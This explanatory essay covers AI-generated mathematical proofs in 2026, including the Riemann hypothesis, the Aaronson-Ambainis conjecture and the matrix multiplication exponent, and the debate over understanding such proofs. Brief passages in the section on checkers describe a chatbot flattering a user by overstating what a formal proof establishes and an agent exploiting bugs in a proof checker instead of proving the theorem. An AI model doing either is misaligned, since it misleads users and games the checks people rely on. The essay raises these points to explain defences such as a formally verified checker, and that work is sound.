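For decades before the announcement, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of very advanced AI, which weakens the objection that AI companies announce whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, making this point. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

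Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

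On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same theorems and passed every check. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, but even the shorter version is a program and doesn't explain the argument to a person.

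Rubinstein is writing such an explanation with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses for which it gave no human-readable proof. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and expects others to simplify it greatly. An automatically written version had passed 250,000 pages, partly because it spelled out obvious steps. Its first theorem began with the fact that a number other than one half is either more or less than one half.

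It is too early to expect new work based on the Riemann proof, but the proof itself seems to draw on an earlier AI result. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI released on 6 October. Alpöge recognised Stepanov's method in it, without the repeated zeros. Alpöge therefore took an idea from one AI proof and, within six weeks, used it with another company's AI to settle a much larger question.

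### A conjecture about quantum computers

Experts have understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture much better. The conjecture concerns how many times a computer must look at its input, a string of zeros and ones, to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Quantum computers sometimes need exponentially fewer looks than ordinary ones, but the known examples mostly rely on a hidden pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether this speedup is also possible on random strings, which rarely have such a pattern.

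They turned the question into one about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating the polynomial's value. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5 x4 + 0.2 x1 x2 + 0.1 x3

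The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x3 is 0.01. Flipping x1 changes f by 0.2, but only when x2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x2 is also 0.02. A computer should therefore read x4 first. If it is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if it is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

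Under the conjecture, if the polynomial has variance v and degree d, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. This rules out the possibility that, with a billion bits, each matters so little that reading a few reveals almost nothing. An ordinary computer can read the influential bit, find the most influential bit in what remains, and continue until the value hardly varies. For most strings, the number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage.

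Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. People had supplied the question, the argument for why it matters and several of the mathematical ideas that the proof extends. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much PSI's system added to the model's own abilities, and he thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If so, AI saved those years, but it still produced something nobody knew, on a problem around which some experts had built their research programmes.

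Four researchers then studied the proof and explained it for other experts, which went well beyond confirming that its steps are valid. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the proof around four main steps and connects each to earlier work on probability and on functions of zeros and ones. It compares parts of the proof with a conjecture of Lovett and Zhang and with a lemma of Reimer's, and gives a simple proof of one special case. The paper proves a weaker numerical bound than the original in order to make the ideas clearer.

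In a message that PSI published, the same researchers said the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way". Neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them. They knew the subject unusually well, having proved a special case of the conjecture in August. They also used Anthropic's public models to help understand the proof. With those advantages, they turned an AI proof into an explanation within weeks, and others can learn from it.

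### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and programs for physics, graphics and AI constantly multiply matrices. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, because the answer has n² entries and each requires about n multiplications. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger matrices reduces the steps to about n^2.81.

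Mathematicians call the best possible exponent ω. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before October 2026 | about 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 4 times |

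In October, OpenAI published a method, found by its model, with an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. The proof is more surprising than the method because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

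For decades, Aaronson had heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2, but the proof shows that it isn't. An assistant trained to agree with experts might well have told them they were right, so flattery can't explain this result.

People contributed the question and half a century of partial answers, while OpenAI's model produced the two proofs. How much anyone has learned from these proofs is less clear than it is for the quantum conjecture. Maier's November article on the exponent reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, which suggests they understood it well enough to reconstruct it. The proof that no method can be faster is newer, and Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand results like this one. The exponent describes only how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices, so it doesn't show whether the new method would speed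 up software in practice.

### What the checker leaves open

A proof can pass every check and still not establish the theorem people think it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which include zero in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse because the proof would pass.

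The Riemann proof is well supported because experts had written and vetted the formal statement for Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other theorems are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, has a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a mistake in such an intricate list would probably have made the theorem false.

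A chatbot can still flatter a user when it describes a formal proof. It could tell her that Lean has confirmed her great theorem when the code proves only a minor step. Somebody has to read the formal statement to catch this.

The checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026, when AI became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of several checkers, written by different people, that accepted the Riemann proof, so the proof would be wrong only if all of them had failed on it.

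A proof checker also doesn't protect people from misunderstanding a theorem's importance. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which most experts already doubted. It doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers or quantum simulations of physics and chemistry.

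### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Under arXiv's new limit, a single submitter would need 30 years to post all the papers. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

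In many sciences, a report of 372 successes from 4,000 attempts should raise suspicion, because some good results will occur by chance, as with the repeated training runs in Epoch's test. But a correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed. The failures matter only for judging how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

The proofs still have to be correct, and only about 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, according to Xena. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers can't be used to estimate the error rate, because people had hardly begun to read the papers. Aaronson (2026) wrote that same day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently hardly any of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

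Counting every paper with Lean code as a machine-checked solution would give too high a total. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that the company released some formalisations before they were finished.

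In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who specialise in formal proof, welcome AI's help and accept that it has become remarkably good at proving theorems. But they warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage, whereas a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximate method is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages Aaronson quotes, she says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She says it includes irrelevant citations and scatters important claims throughout the text. To get a clear version of one claim, she had to ask OpenAI's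 Astra model to combine pieces from all over the paper.

Moshkovitz also saw something new in the proof. Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes that specialists would have expected. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. One expert's first reading can't establish how useful the code will be, but it is evidence that a badly written AI proof can contain a real idea.

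### Solving problems and understanding them

The argument over whether this counts as progress is older than the proofs. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treated proving theorems as only one part of the answer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand why it was true, and a long computer calculation didn't explain that.

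Thurston had also seen fast progress drive people away from a field. Early in his career, he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians found his papers hard to absorb, and within a few years many had left the subject. Some advised students to avoid it, saying Thurston was cleaning it out, but he believed plenty of interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching the background and his way of thinking, and the field thrived.

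People are confident in the Riemann proof because of the formal checks, and most of the critical thinking about its ideas has yet to happen. This qualifies Thurston's argument in the essay that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists made a similar case in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the medallists also judged that AI companies harm mathematics and mathematicians by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

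The declaration came out before the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the quantum conjecture, and before OpenAI's 722 papers. The most convincing reply to it is Blanc and colleagues' explanation of the quantum proof, although they didn't write it as a reply. Four experts could not have reduced an AI proof to a few central ideas and related each to earlier work if such proofs contained nothing but verified steps. Moshkovitz's new code and the October result that Alpöge drew on are also evidence that AI proofs contain more than that.

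Aaronson goes further, comparing the moment to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope. On this view, knowing which statements are true is a discovery in itself, and explanations can follow. For example, researchers can stop trying to show that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is 2. Anyone who wants to understand matrix multiplication can now ask why ω is 9/4, which nobody knew was the right question before 2026.

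The medallists objected to treating solved problems as the goal, whereas these replies answer the claim that AI proofs are empty. Experts have explained a few of the proofs, or found ideas in them, but that doesn't show that understanding keeps pace when problems are solved faster. It took four specialists to explain one proof. At that rate, OpenAI's October results alone would need nearly 1,500 such assignments, though many would be easier.

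Gusev and Bernal Neira share the medallists' concern that rushed announcements can come before mathematicians understand a result or properly credit earlier work. But they don't think aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. Anyone with access to capable models can do it, so they expect it to continue whether or not mathematicians approve, and would rather discuss how universities and journals should adapt.

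### Who will study the proofs

Researchers are already running short of attention for new results. Aaronson mentions a new theorem by Yupan Liu, who used AI to show that quantum interactive proofs with two messages are as powerful as those with three or more. This would have been one of the top results in its area in 2025, but in November 2026 Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened.

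AI can help people read proofs as well as write them. Blanc and colleagues, Rubinstein, and Moshkovitz all used it to read proofs, and it may get much better at explaining them. But people can learn less when AI does the work for them, and someone who reads a clear summary may still be unable to use the method on a new problem. Tao has proposed a rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on what they publish, which would directly test their understanding.

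Explaining AI proofs also requires people who want to be mathematicians. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. These are only expectations, and many may stay, but mathematicians also left foliations while there was still plenty to do. Blanc and colleagues could explain the quantum proof so quickly partly because they had worked on the problem before AI solved it, and a field that loses its young researchers will have fewer people with that experience.
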